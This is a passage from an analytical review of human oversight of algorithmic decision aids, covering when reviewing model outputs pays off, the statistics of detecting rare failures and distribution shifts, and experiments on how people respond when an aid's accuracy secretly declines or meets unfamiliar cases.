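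The claim about legitimacy assumes that agencies would have rejected some of these systems or made them safer without the promise of oversight. A survey of policies can show that oversight is a condition of use, but not how often agencies would have chosen differently without it. Green also defines human oversight as a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction, so his evidence is mainly about whether people correct individual predictions, and less about whether staff might notice over several weeks that a system has broken.

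Defenders of human review would reply that Green is describing bad oversight, and that experts with enough time and real authority would do better. But organisations often automate to save time. Green told the *Financial Times* that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

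Green would let governments keep using algorithms and human oversight, but an agency would first have to justify a system in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and win public approval. Defenders of well-designed review could accept that burden of proof. It would be hard to meet for rare failures, because an agency can test its reviewers on errors it plants among the outputs, but not on a kind of error nobody has imagined yet.

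## How rare and how costly a failure must be for review to pay

A single inequality can weigh the benefit of review in rare, costly failures against its cost in ordinary cases. Over a large number of cases, review pays when

p · h · L > (1 − p) · q · l + c

The left side is the average benefit per case. p is the share of cases that a failure hits, h is the chance that the reviewer corrects such a case, and L is the loss that each correction avoids. The right side is the average cost per case. In ordinary cases, q is the rate of harmful overrides minus the rate of helpful ones, and l is the loss from one harmful override. c is the cost of reviewing any case. If reviewers improve ordinary decisions on balance, q is negative, but the experiments in which people made a strong model's decisions worse on average suggest that q is often positive.

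### An invented example

Suppose a failure occurs in one case in 10,000 and correcting it saves $100,000. Each review costs $2, and reviewers make a net 2% of ordinary decisions worse, losing $100 each time. Over 10,000 cases, the organisation spends $20,000 on reviews and loses about $20,000 to harmful overrides. With one failure expected in those cases, review breaks even if the reviewer has a 40% chance of correcting it.

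The table gives the break-even value of h for other values of p and L, with the remaining figures unchanged.

| Share of cases hit (p) | L = $10,000 | L = $100,000 | L = $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 40% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | cannot pay | 40% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | cannot pay | cannot pay | 40% |

If failures are rare enough or cause small enough losses, review costs more than it saves, even if the reviewer corrects every failure. So a tenfold change in the probability of failure, p, or the loss per failure, L, can turn a clear case for review into a clear case against it. Two people who agree about how good reviewers are may still disagree about whether review is worthwhile because one expects failures to be ten times as common as the other does.

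The break-even value of h is also sensitive to q. It rises from 40% to 70% if reviewers make 5% of ordinary decisions worse instead of 2%, and it reaches 100% at 8%. A reviewer can't usually raise h without raising q. Suppose, in the simple model of visual search, that failures make an average impression of 2 instead of 3. A reviewer who overrides whenever the impression exceeds 2.15 corrects 44% of failures and wrongly overrides 1.6% of ordinary cases, for a net gain of about $0.80 per case. If they lower the threshold to 1, they correct 84% of failures but wrongly override 16% of ordinary cases, and review loses about $9.50 per case.

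### Reviewing only some cases

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives a rule for deciding which fields of a scanned document a person should check. Checking a field pays if the chance that the software is wrong exceeds r + c/L, where r is the chance that the field is still wrong after review, c is the cost of a check and L is the cost of an error. If r is 1% and a check costs $2, a field where an error costs $100 is worth checking when the software has more than a 3% chance of being wrong. Where an error costs $10,000, the threshold is about 1%, so no single confidence level is right for every field.

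*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that an organisation that can do only a limited number of reviews should start with the cases where the expected savings are largest. Each further review then saves no more than the one before. In the invented example, if software flags 5% of cases and these contain 60% of the failures, the break-even value of h among flagged cases falls from 40% to about 3%.

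The proof assumes that the model's stated probabilities are accurate, but a distribution shift can make them inaccurate. If a novel failure looks routine to the software, the flagged 5% of cases may contain only 5% of the failures. The break-even value among the flagged cases is then 40% again, and nobody reviews the other 95% of failures.

A reviewer who expects few errors may also stop looking for them. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a worker who checks AI-written drafts only for as long as it is worth the time. Suppose finding an error takes five minutes on average, fixing it takes ten, and an error that slips through takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%, of drafts are wrong. A worker who believes 0.5% are wrong will sensibly check nothing. If a shift raises the true rate (p in the inequality) to 5% and nobody tells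 the worker, h is zero and every error gets through. By Lijo's formula, about 16 more minutes are then lost per draft than with the right amount of checking.

### Why accuracy studies cannot settle p

If failures occur independently at a rate p, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. A study of 1,000 cases without a failure is therefore compatible with a rate of zero, at which review would never be worthwhile, and with a rate of 0.3%, which is 30 times the rate in the invented example. At 0.3%, review would be worthwhile if the reviewer corrected just over 1% of failures.

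If failures occur once per 10,000 cases, a study of 1,000 cases has only a 10% chance of including one. To show with 95% confidence that even a perfect reviewer would not be worth the cost, researchers would have to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 25,000, which takes 75,000 cases without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean result is under a higher and a lower rate of harm. The rarer the harm, the less one can learn from a clean result of a given size. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of all failures, so that in the example review is worth its cost at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 20,000. A run of 1,000 clean cases is 95% as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, so it barely helps to choose between them. By Kaur's formula, it would take about 60,000 clean cases for the result to be one-twentieth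 as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one.

Larger samples help only if future cases resemble the tested ones. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the chance that the next case will contain a kind of failure not yet seen in testing. A developer can recalculate the bound after every test and stop testing once it is low enough. With records of AI coding sessions, it took about 3,000 sessions on average to bring the bound below 10%. The method can account for a known difference between test cases and real ones. But Li and colleagues point out that if a rate can change arbitrarily from one case to the next, past cases provide no information about future ones.

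For distribution shifts, the relevant sample size is therefore the number of periods in which a shift could have happened. A hospital that processes 100,000 cases in a year without a shift has only one observation. Even ten such years would leave an upper bound of about 26% on the chance of a shift in any one year, assuming that chance stays constant.

### When one shift hits many cases

The 3/n bound assumes independent failures, and the example treats each failure as a separate event that a reviewer either corrects or misses. But a distribution shift can spoil thousands of outputs for the same reason. Reviewers then have many chances to notice the problem, and their combined reports may reveal it even if each reviewer rarely catches it. The Michigan nurses' combined complaints about alerts served as this kind of warning.

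Suppose that reviewers normally complain about 2% of outputs and a shift raises this to 3%. A standard formula, given in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, shows how many cases it takes to detect the rise:

N = [(1.645 · √(r₀(1 − r₀)) + 0.842 · √(r₁(1 − r₁))) / (r₁ − r₀)]²

Here r₀ is the old complaint rate and r₁ is the new one. The number 1.645 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.842 sets the chance of detecting a real rise at 80%. With rates of 2% and 3%, N is about 1,400, or 1,500 with a correction the handbook recommends. A batch of 1,400 cases would produce about 28 complaints before the shift and about 42 after it. Raising the alarm at 37 or more complaints gives roughly the intended error rates.

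A reviewer who sees 20 cases a day needs 70 working days to see 1,400 cases, but 35 such reviewers who pool their reports need only two days.

Pooled reports can also reveal a shift when each reviewer misses most of the bad outputs. If a shift spoils 10% of outputs and reviewers notice only one bad output in ten, complaints still rise by one percentage point. Suppose the shift would last for 20,000 cases if nobody recognised it, and so produce 2,000 bad outputs. Reviewers who simply fixed what they noticed would let 1,800 through. If their pooled reports led someone to stop the model after 1,400 cases, only 126 would get through. That raises h, the share of bad outputs that review prevents, from 10% to 94%, even though reviewers still notice only one in ten. A mistaken report also usually does less harm than a mistaken override, so staff can report doubts that are too weak to justify changing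 a decision.

This benefit depends on somebody adding up the reports. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American databases. Officials who run the vaccine side-effect database look for side effects that people report unusually often, and have discovered some this way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint in its database to the company concerned, which must respond. Academics have found troubling patterns in those complaints, but Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted.

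### How pooled reports can fail

Reviewers with the same training and the same screen may miss the same things. Suppose reviewers notice 20% of the bad outputs from half of all shifts, and none from the other half. They still notice 10% on average, but no matter how many reviewers there are, their pooled reports can't reveal more than half of the shifts.

Even partial overlap in reviewers' errors reduces the value of adding more reviewers. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) shows that dependent sources are worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, often very few. If n people make equally accurate estimates and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, their average is as precise as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 reviewers are worth about nine independent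 ones, and adding more can never raise that above ten.

Many reports are never filed. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a review by the US health department's inspector general, found that staff often did not regard the missing events as harm or said that recording them was not standard practice. If reviewers file only half of their complaints, the rates in the example fall to 1% and 1.5%, and detecting the rise takes about 2,800 cases instead of 1,400. If they file one in ten, it takes about 14,300. A filing rate that low is plausible, since *Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a guide for drug-safety staff, suggests multiplying reported cases by up to ten to allow for under-reporting.

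A steady level of under-reporting only delays detection, but a change in people's willingness to report can produce a false alarm or hide a real rise. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) addresses a similar problem in using reports to find groups that a system harms more than others. If a group files at most 25% more reports per harmful event than the average, but files 1.75 times its expected share of reports, its rate of harm must be at least 1.75 / 1.25, or 1.4, times the average. The same reasoning applies to a rise over time. If complaints rise from 2% to 3%, a factor of 1.5, but a recent news story could have made staff 25% more likely to complain, the model may account for a factor of only 1.5 / 1.25, or 1.2.

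The figure of 1,400 cases also assumes a known and stable baseline. If the organisation has to estimate the old complaint rate from past cases, it needs about 3,000 cases from before the shift and 3,000 from after it. An unstable baseline is worse. Suppose the underlying rate normally varies between periods by a standard deviation of half a percentage point, perhaps because of the seasons or new staff. An alarm at 37 complaints per 1,400 cases will then go off in about 16% of normal periods instead of 5%. Raising the threshold to bring false alarms back to 5% cuts the chance of detecting the shift to just under half. Collecting more cases within the same period can't raise that chance above 64%, because the underlying rate in that period may itself be unusual.

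Frequent checking adds false alarms even when the baseline is stable. A 5% test on every batch will produce a false alarm about every 20 batches, or 28,000 cases. Someone who checks the total after each new complaint and stops as soon as it seems high will get more false alarms. Li et al. and Dai, Gradu et al. both use sequential tests, which keep the overall risk of error within a set limit however often people look.

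### Measuring h and q under shift

An organisation can estimate c, l and perhaps L from its own records, and can roughly guess p from the history of similar events. But h and q depend on how reviewers behave, so researchers have to measure them under shift. Reviewers may find the errors from a shift easier or harder to spot than ordinary ones. After seeing several bad outputs, they may also start to override good ones, which would raise q. For pooled reports, researchers also need to know how often reviewers report what they notice.

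Failures that occur once in 10,000 cases are too rare to study by waiting for them, since collecting about 20 would take 200,000 cases. Researchers can plant failures instead, but a small number gives only an imprecise estimate. If reviewers correct 8 of 20 planted failures, the estimate of h is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 64%. In the invented example, review is clearly worthwhile at some values in that interval and clearly not at others. With 40 corrections out of 100, the interval narrows to between 30% and 50%. Measuring a q of about 2% to within one percentage point takes at least 750 ordinary cases.

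## Experiments in which a decision aid secretly gets worse

Researchers can simulate a distribution shift in the laboratory by letting people work with a decision aid for a while and then making its advice worse without telling them. Few experiments do this. In other studies of bad advice, the aid is equally poor throughout. They measure how much harm the advice does, but they can't show whether people notice a change.

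### A fall from 90% to 45% accuracy

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) reports four experiments in which the advice got worse, two in a laboratory with 61 students and two online with 70 people. In one task, participants sorted coloured shapes into two types by rules they had to work out from examples. In the other, they judged whether pictures of faces and objects were photographs or AI-generated images. Everyone first classified 216 images alone, then classified the same images in a second session with advice they believed came from an AI.

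In fact, the researchers generated the advice at random, giving each piece a 90% chance of being right in the first three blocks of 24 images. The chance fell to 75%, 60% and 45% in the next three blocks and returned to 90% for the last three. Participants received feedback during practice but not on these images.

According to the published counts, participants were right about 66% of the time alone and 79% with advice. The advice was right 80% of the time, so they would have done about as well by always following it. They overrode 55% of the wrong advice and 14% of the right advice. Their accuracy fell from 67% alone to 55% on images with wrong advice, and rose from 66% to 86% on images with right advice. Practice may explain part of the overall gain, because the session with advice always came second.

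Peters and Scharlau measured performance with d′, the distance in standard deviations between the impressions that the two categories make on a participant. It was 2.0 before the decline, 1.3 to 1.4 during it and 2.0 again afterwards. Someone with no bias towards either answer would be right about 84%, 75% and 84% of the time at these values. During the decline, participants therefore kept correcting individual errors and still did much better than the advice, which was right only 60% of the time on average.

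However, participants showed little sign of changing how they used the aid. If they had accepted right and wrong advice at the same rates throughout the session, their accuracy would have fallen from 82% to 73%, about as much as it actually fell. The researchers had expected participants to do better after the decline than before it, because seeing so many errors would teach them to reject bad advice, but found no such improvement.

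Participants rated how much they trusted, distrusted and used the advice at five points in the session. At the end of the decline, they trusted it less and distrusted it more than at the two earlier points. Their ratings had not clearly changed at the second of these, just after accuracy had dropped to 75%. When the advice recovered, trust and distrust stayed near their new levels, but participants reported using the advice as much as they had at the start.

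The paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. Its abstract says that trust rose and distrust fell, and the signs in its regression tables seem to fit this. But its results section, discussion and conclusion report that trust fell. Peters's dissertation, *Healthy Distrust in the Context of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, a news item from the research group TRR 318, also report that trust fell. The abstract is probably mistaken, and others can check this against the data the researchers have put online.

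If trust did fall, participants had some sense that the system was failing but kept using it much as before. Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau (2026), in *Assessing healthy distrust in human-AI interaction*, argue that reliance alone can't show whether someone has noticed an error, because people may notice it and follow the advice anyway. They measured how the visual attention of 49 students responded to right and wrong labels on pairs of shapes. Wrong labels reduced the students' overall capacity for visual attention, but they found no sign that this helped the students judge the labels.

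### How much there was to notice

Without feedback, Peters and Scharlau's participants could check the advice only against their own judgment, which was wrong a third of the time. The table gives the expected numbers for each block of 24 images. A disagreement is an image on which the participant's unaided answer would differ from the advice. Expected disagreements are calculated as if participants' errors were independent of the advice's errors, and expected overrides as if participants' rates of overriding right and wrong advice each stayed constant throughout.

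| Blocks | Chance that advice is right | Wrong advice | Disagreements | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 and 7–9 | 90% | 2.4 | 8.8 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 6.0 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 5 | 60% | 9.6 | 11.2 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 45% | 13.2 | 12.4 | 8.8 |

By the sixth block, wrong advice was more than five times as common as at the start, but disagreements were only about 40% more common. In the fourth block, a participant would have disagreed with about one more piece of advice than usual. Chance alone often changes the number of disagreements by two or three, so it is not surprising that trust had not clearly changed by then.

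The number of overrides would double by the sixth block even if nobody became more suspicious, because there were more errors to override. Detecting the first step, from 4.4 overrides per block to 5.9, would take about 270 decisions by the formula given earlier for pooled complaints. A dozen participants make that many in a single block. An organisation that counted overrides and knew their normal rate could therefore have detected the decline before the participants' ratings clearly changed.

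### Judging a model by agreement

People seem to judge a model by comparing it with themselves. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked 301 crowd workers to predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones people usually felt confident about. The model agreed with the majority's answer in 40%, 70% or 100% of these cases, depending on the group, but in every group it was right in 14 of the 20. Nobody received any feedback.

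Participants then saw ten harder cases, and every group received the same advice. Those whose model had agreed with them most often were more willing to change their answers to match it than those whose model had agreed least, by about half a standard deviation. They also thought their model was more accurate, although all three models had been equally accurate, and they tended to follow it more even when it was wrong.

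This experiment suggests which declines in accuracy people are likely to miss, although it did not test whether they notice a decline, because the model's accuracy never changed. If a shift leads a model to make the same mistakes as its reviewers, they will go on agreeing with it and may think it is working well. They may also think a model has got worse after an update that enables it to avoid their mistakes, because they will disagree with it more.

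In a second experiment, with 466 people, Lu and Yin told participants after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. After that, participants' reliance on the model depended mainly on this figure and no longer on how often the model had agreed with them. An accuracy figure can therefore outweigh a reviewer's own impressions. This helps if the figure is recent, but after a shift an old figure could lead reviewers to trust a model that is no longer reliable.

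### An instruction to be sceptical

Peters and Scharlau also tested whether people use failing advice better if they expect errors. They told all participants that the AI had done very well in a validation test but still made some mistakes. They encouraged half to use its classifications. They told the other half that some errors would be obvious to humans and that intuition was a useful guide to the rest. They also asked this second group to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

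The instruction made almost no difference. Sceptical participants overrode 56% of the wrong advice, compared with 54% in the other group, and 15% of the right advice, compared with 14%. Their d′ was 0.85 higher than in the session without advice, and the other group's was 0.89 higher. The only clear difference was that sceptical participants gained slightly less from right advice. The instruction seemed to help in only one of the four experiments, the laboratory version of the shapes task, and to do slight harm in two others. It is therefore safer to conclude that it did no measurable good than that it made people perform worse.

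Even if the small differences in overriding were real, they would have brought no net benefit while the aid worked normally. With advice that is right 90% of the time, the sceptical group would have corrected about two more errors per 1,000 images but rejected about seven more right answers.

Participants probably understood the instruction, since those in the laboratory heard and read it and those online had to summarise it in their own words. Peters suggests that their experience of the advice may have influenced them more than a single instruction at the start. He also thinks that repeated reminders might work better than one.

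### A larger fall, with feedback

People should notice a fall in accuracy much more easily when they learn the outcome of each decision immediately. *Experimental data on trial-by-trial AI assistance, feedback, human confidence and decisions* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 100 people solved 30 chess puzzles with an AI's help. On each puzzle, participants chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move, received feedback on it, and then rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves. During the session, the share of the AI's suggestions that were right fell from 80% to 20% for one group and rose from 20% to 80% for the other.

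If an aid is right 80% of the time, the chance of its next three suggestions all being wrong is less than 1%. At 20% accuracy, that chance is 51%. Someone who followed the suggestions and paid attention to the feedback should therefore have had good evidence of the change within a few puzzles.

But people may draw the wrong conclusion from that evidence. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate*, poor AI performance lowered chess players' confidence in themselves, and this self-confidence drove their decisions to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. Players who learn that a suggestion they followed was bad may partly blame their own judgment. In the wider research project, self-confidence and confidence in the AI had opposite effects on whether people accepted the AI's input. If greater self-confidence makes people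 less willing to accept advice, a failing aid could make some users more willing to follow it.

The chess experiment made the change easier to notice than most real shifts would be. Accuracy fell by 60 percentage points, and feedback came after every move. A loan reviewer might face a five-point drop and wait months to learn the outcomes.

### Habits learned from a steady aid

How people respond to a failure also depends on how the aid behaved before it. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), 24 adults in a flight simulation tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges. Sixteen gauge faults occurred in each ten-minute block, and the software corrected most of them. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had to notice the fault on the gauge. Participants knew the software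 could miss faults.

The software always corrected 14 of the 16 faults for some participants and nine for others. For the rest, it alternated between 14 and nine every ten minutes. After 100 minutes, spread over four sessions, the researchers switched it off for the last 20 minutes and left all the faults to the participants.

After the first four blocks, people whose software had varied were catching more than 80% of the faults it missed. Those with steady software kept catching a much smaller share. They improved once the software stopped working entirely, but they never caught up with the other group, whom the earlier changes had kept alert.

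The number of faults the steady software missed made no significant difference. This is a little surprising, because the prevalence effect might lead us to expect better performance from participants who had seven faults to catch in each block than from those who had two. But a real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small.

People seem to have become inattentive in this way only when they had other work to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported two experiments with 40 people in all. When participants had three tasks, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at detecting the software's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When they had only the gauges to watch, they detected the failures very efficiently in both cases. A nurse who reads alerts while treating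 patients is more like the participants with three tasks.

A model that has worked steadily for two years may therefore leave its reviewers poorly prepared for a sudden failure. The simulation also made failures easier to see than they would be in many real systems, because every missed fault showed on a gauge.

People who use a model for a while learn which of its answers they can accept and which they should check. An update can then cause trouble even if it improves the model's average accuracy, because it may introduce errors in cases where users had learned to trust the model. Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2019) in which people worked with a simulated AI. After the 75th round, an update broke the expectations users had formed, and the joint performance of people and AI fell. An organisation can therefore cause a shift of its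 own by installing a better model without telling reviewers where the new errors are.

### Advice that is bad from the start

Experiments with a consistently bad aid show how readily people accept poor advice they have no reason to expect. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) used transcripts of a 1950s American television show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. The language model GPT-4 picked the right contestant in 56% of 132 transcripts. The researchers combined its right and wrong guesses to create advisors that were right 20%, 40% or 60% of the time.

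Participants first judged five transcripts alone, then saw the AI's guess for each and could switch to it. Those who were not told that their advisor was right only 20% of the time ended up significantly less accurate than they had been alone. When the researchers disclosed the advisor's accuracy, participants relied on it less and the loss disappeared. The advisor that was right 60% of the time improved people's accuracy whether or not they knew how good it was.

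Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute the harm to people expecting more from the poor advisors than their accuracy justified. GPT-4's age matters little to the result, because the researchers set each advisor's accuracy by choosing which guesses to show. A reviewer whose model has just failed resembles a participant with the undisclosed 20% advisor, but has more reason for misplaced confidence because the model used to work. The participants saw only five transcripts, though, so they had little chance to learn from experience.

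People do not necessarily make fewer errors as they gain experience with a faulty aid. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), 100 people classified images with a simulated AI that was consistently wrong about one kind of image, and 99 others worked without it. The assisted group made more errors on that kind of image, and these errors increased between the first and second blocks of trials. In the third block, when the assisted group worked without the AI, its errors fell but remained more common than in the unassisted group.

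In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), participants classified images of samples containing dark and light cells. When the AI gave wrong advice on samples with 60% dark cells, unwarned participants misclassified 35% of them, compared with 4% for participants without an AI. After the researchers removed the AI, the unwarned participants still misclassified 24% of these samples, compared with 6% for the group that never had an AI.

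This lasting effect is a particular problem for system-level detection. If reviewers start making a model's mistakes themselves, they will agree with it more often over time, and Lu and Yin's results suggest that this will increase their trust in it. Turning off the model would not immediately restore their judgment. But both experiments used an aid that was wrong about the same kind of image from the start, and people who had first learned to classify well on their own might be harder to mislead.

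### Students and crowd workers in place of experts

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online. Researchers often choose tasks that need no training, as Lu and Yin did with speed dating. Peters and Scharlau excluded computer science students from their laboratory experiments because those students would be less likely to believe the cover story about the AI. They did not check whether participants could recognise bad advice, and they suggest that scepticism may help only people who know the subject.

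Peters and Scharlau's participants were right about two-thirds of the time when working alone. Suppose instead that an expert is right 95% of the time and that the expert and the aid err independently. When the aid is 90% accurate, they will disagree on about 3.4 images in a block of 24. Disagreements almost double to 6.6 when the aid's accuracy drops to 75%, and reach 13 at 45%. For the participants, the drop from 90% to 75% would have added only about one disagreement per block, so an expert would have a far better chance of noticing the decline early.

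However, Peters, Biermeier and Scharlau question whether someone who can always recognise an AI's errors would need its help. Organisations often introduce a model because experts find the task difficult. In the study of brain dysfunction discussed earlier, experienced clinicians working alone were right less often than Peters and Scharlau's participants were about the images. Students and crowd workers may therefore stand in reasonably well for experts who are unsure themselves, but poorly for experts who can see at a glance that an output is wrong.

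Experts at work can also get information that participants could not, for example by examining a patient, calling the family or asking a colleague whether the advice has seemed odd that week. Participants also faced smaller consequences for mistakes. In Peters and Scharlau's laboratory experiments, the three best performers received an extra €40, which gave people some reason to try but put them under far less pressure than working on a hospital ward would.

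Experiments that last an hour or two also don't show how reviewers behave after months with the same model. Peters and Scharlau's participants saw only 72 pieces of advice before the decline began, and a reviewer who checks 20 outputs a day sees that many in less than four days. With long experience, reviewers might learn how many errors are normal, or they might stop checking, as Parasuraman's results suggest.

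The experiments in which the aid changed also measured participants' performance and their opinions of the aid, but gave them no obvious way to report that it had broken. Unlike the nurses in Michigan, participants who became suspicious of the AI could only reject its next suggestion or rate it lower.

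## Experiments with cases unlike the training data

A model whose overall accuracy hasn't changed can still handle some cases badly because its training data included none like them. A reviewer then only needs to notice that the case is unusual for the model, not that something has changed over time. Ideally, reviewers would trust the model less on such cases and leave its other outputs alone.

### Young defendants and short biographies

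Liu and colleagues tested this with three datasets. The first covered 40,551 American defendants, and the task was to predict who would violate the terms of pretrial release by being arrested again or missing a court date. The second, COMPAS, covered 7,214 defendants, and the task was to predict who would reoffend within two years. In the third, people had to tell from an online biography whether someone was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor.

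The researchers trained simple models on defendants aged 25 or over (26 or over for COMPAS) and on biographies of at least 281 characters. Younger defendants and shorter biographies served as out-of-distribution cases. For each task, 1,296 crowd workers judged ten ordinary cases and ten out-of-distribution ones. Half saw the model's prediction for each case, with the features behind it highlighted. The other half judged the cases without predictions, though most of these workers had seen some predictions during their own training. The screen did not show which cases were unlike the models' training data.

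The table gives the accuracy of the model and of people who never had its help. In the two tasks about defendants, guessing would be right half the time.

| Task | Cases | People alone | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrial violation | Ordinary | 60.9% | 68.4% |
| Pretrial violation | Out-of-distribution | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Ordinary | 60.0% | 65.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Out-of-distribution | 54.5% | 56.1% |
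| Profession | Ordinary | 63.5% | 84.1% |
| Profession | Out-of-distribution | 68.4% | 76.6% |

On ordinary cases, people who saw the model's predictions did worse than the model alone in all three tasks. On out-of-distribution cases, the gap was significantly smaller, but they rarely beat the model. In the pretrial task, two of the three groups who saw predictions did slightly better than the model, but the difference was not statistically significant. No group who saw predictions beat the model in the COMPAS task, and all of them did clearly worse than it in the biographies task.

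The gap narrowed largely because the model got worse. In the pretrial task, the model's accuracy fell by 13 points, while people working alone lost five. So people also found young defendants harder to judge, even though people had not been trained on older ones. People alone did better on the out-of-distribution cases only in the biography task.

Liu and colleagues also chose their cases to produce a large drop in the model's accuracy. They picked the age and length limits that reduced it most, then drew five random samples of cases and kept the one with the largest drop. This is a reasonable way to study how people respond to a serious decline, but real shifts may give people less opportunity to outperform the model.

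### Agreement without trust

In the pretrial task, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on young defendants than on older ones. They were also less likely to agree with its wrong predictions. Agreement also fell among participants who had never seen a prediction, for whom agreeing only means happening to give the same answer as the model. The drop therefore shows that people and the model judged young defendants differently, but not necessarily that people had a well-placed distrust of the model.

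The COMPAS results give more reason for doubt. All three groups who judged cases without predictions agreed with the model significantly less on young defendants, but only one of the three groups who saw predictions did. Perhaps seeing the predictions led people to agree with the model where they otherwise would not have.

People agreed with the model slightly more often on short biographies than on longer ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that the short texts left people unsure of the answer, so they relied on the model.

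Some participants could also change a defendant's details, such as age or number of arrests, and see how this affected the prediction. In the tasks about defendants, these participants found the model's help more useful than participants with fixed explanations did. But they were no more accurate and accepted wrong predictions just as readily.

### Why people might rely more on a worse model

In *You'd Better Stop!*, Chiang and Yin (2021) found that people relied on a model more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) call this finding surprising and discuss it alongside the results of Liu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2022 paper.

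The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' clearest sign of lower trust also appeared in people who received no advice, and their biography result is in the same direction as Chiang and Yin's. According to Liu and colleagues, Chiang and Yin studied people who were aware of the shift. That awareness probably doesn't explain the greater reliance Chiang and Yin found, because it should make people more cautious, if anything.

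A better explanation is that people compare the model with themselves. Suppose a person is right on 85% of ordinary cases and 60% of unusual ones, while a model is right on 80% of ordinary cases and 70% of unusual ones. If the person has to use either their own judgment or the model's for all the cases in a group, they should use their own on the ordinary cases and the model's on the unusual ones, even though the model is less accurate on unusual cases than on ordinary ones. Relying more on a model when it is less accurate is a mistake only if its accuracy has fallen more than the person's. In Liu and colleagues' pretrial task, the model's accuracy did fall more than people's, and its 7.5-point lead over them disappeared.

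When cases differ from the training data, people may not be able to tell whether their own accuracy or the model's has dropped more. Lu and Yin found that people without feedback judge a model by how often it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. People can come to trust a model this way on ordinary cases and may then trust it on unusual ones, where they are too unsure to check it.

A case can be unlike a model's training data without looking unusual to a human reviewer. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines how people predict an AI's performance from how hard a task seems for humans. Judging by difficulty would not help with young defendants, because a 22-year-old's record looks much like a 40-year-old's. Only someone who knew the training data would realise that it included no one so young. Professional skill may not help either. The same paper cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua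 and colleagues (2023) in which highly trained consultants became less productive with the language model GPT-4 when they misjudged whether a task was beyond it.

People can sometimes find a model's weak areas if they look for them in advance. Lai and colleagues asked 240 crowd workers to explore how a model classified online comments and to choose keywords that marked where it could be trusted. The model would then report only comments that it classified as toxic and that contained one of those keywords. This made the reports more precise, whether the model was trained on the community's own comments or on different data. The combination also beat the keywords alone when the model was trained on the community's comments, but the keywords alone did at least as well when it was trained on different data.

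The researchers also tried a version of their model in a real Reddit discussion group. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it reported too many harmless comments. Like the nurses in Michigan, these moderators could see the many false alarms for themselves.

### The same correction for every case

When a model's output is a number, reviewers must decide whether to change it and by how much. In *Warnings and Endorsements* (2024), DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues studied how people adjust a model's predictions when some cases are outliers, with values unlike those in the training data. Outliers needed larger adjustments, but participants who saw both outliers and ordinary cases adjusted the two too similarly. Their predictions were 143% to 176% further from the best possible ones than those of participants who saw only ordinary cases or only outliers.

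Suppose a model prices ordinary houses correctly but prices very large ones $20,000 too low. A reviewer who sees equal numbers of both adds $10,000 to every price. Ordinary houses are now priced $10,000 too high and very large ones $10,000 too low. The average size of the error is still $10,000, because the reviewer has only moved half of the error from large houses to ordinary ones.

If just one house in 100 is very large, the same habit does much more harm. Adding $10,000 to every price raises the model's average error from $200 to $10,000. A reviewer who sensibly stops adjusting brings the average back to $200 but leaves the errors on large houses uncorrected. A uniform adjustment can't protect against rare failures without making ordinary predictions much worse.

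A reviewer who partly distinguishes the two kinds of house might add $8,000 to the price of an ordinary one and $12,000 to the price of a large one, and so be off by $8,000 on each. If reviewers who see only one kind are typically off by $3,000, this reviewer's error is 167% larger, which is within the range that DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found.

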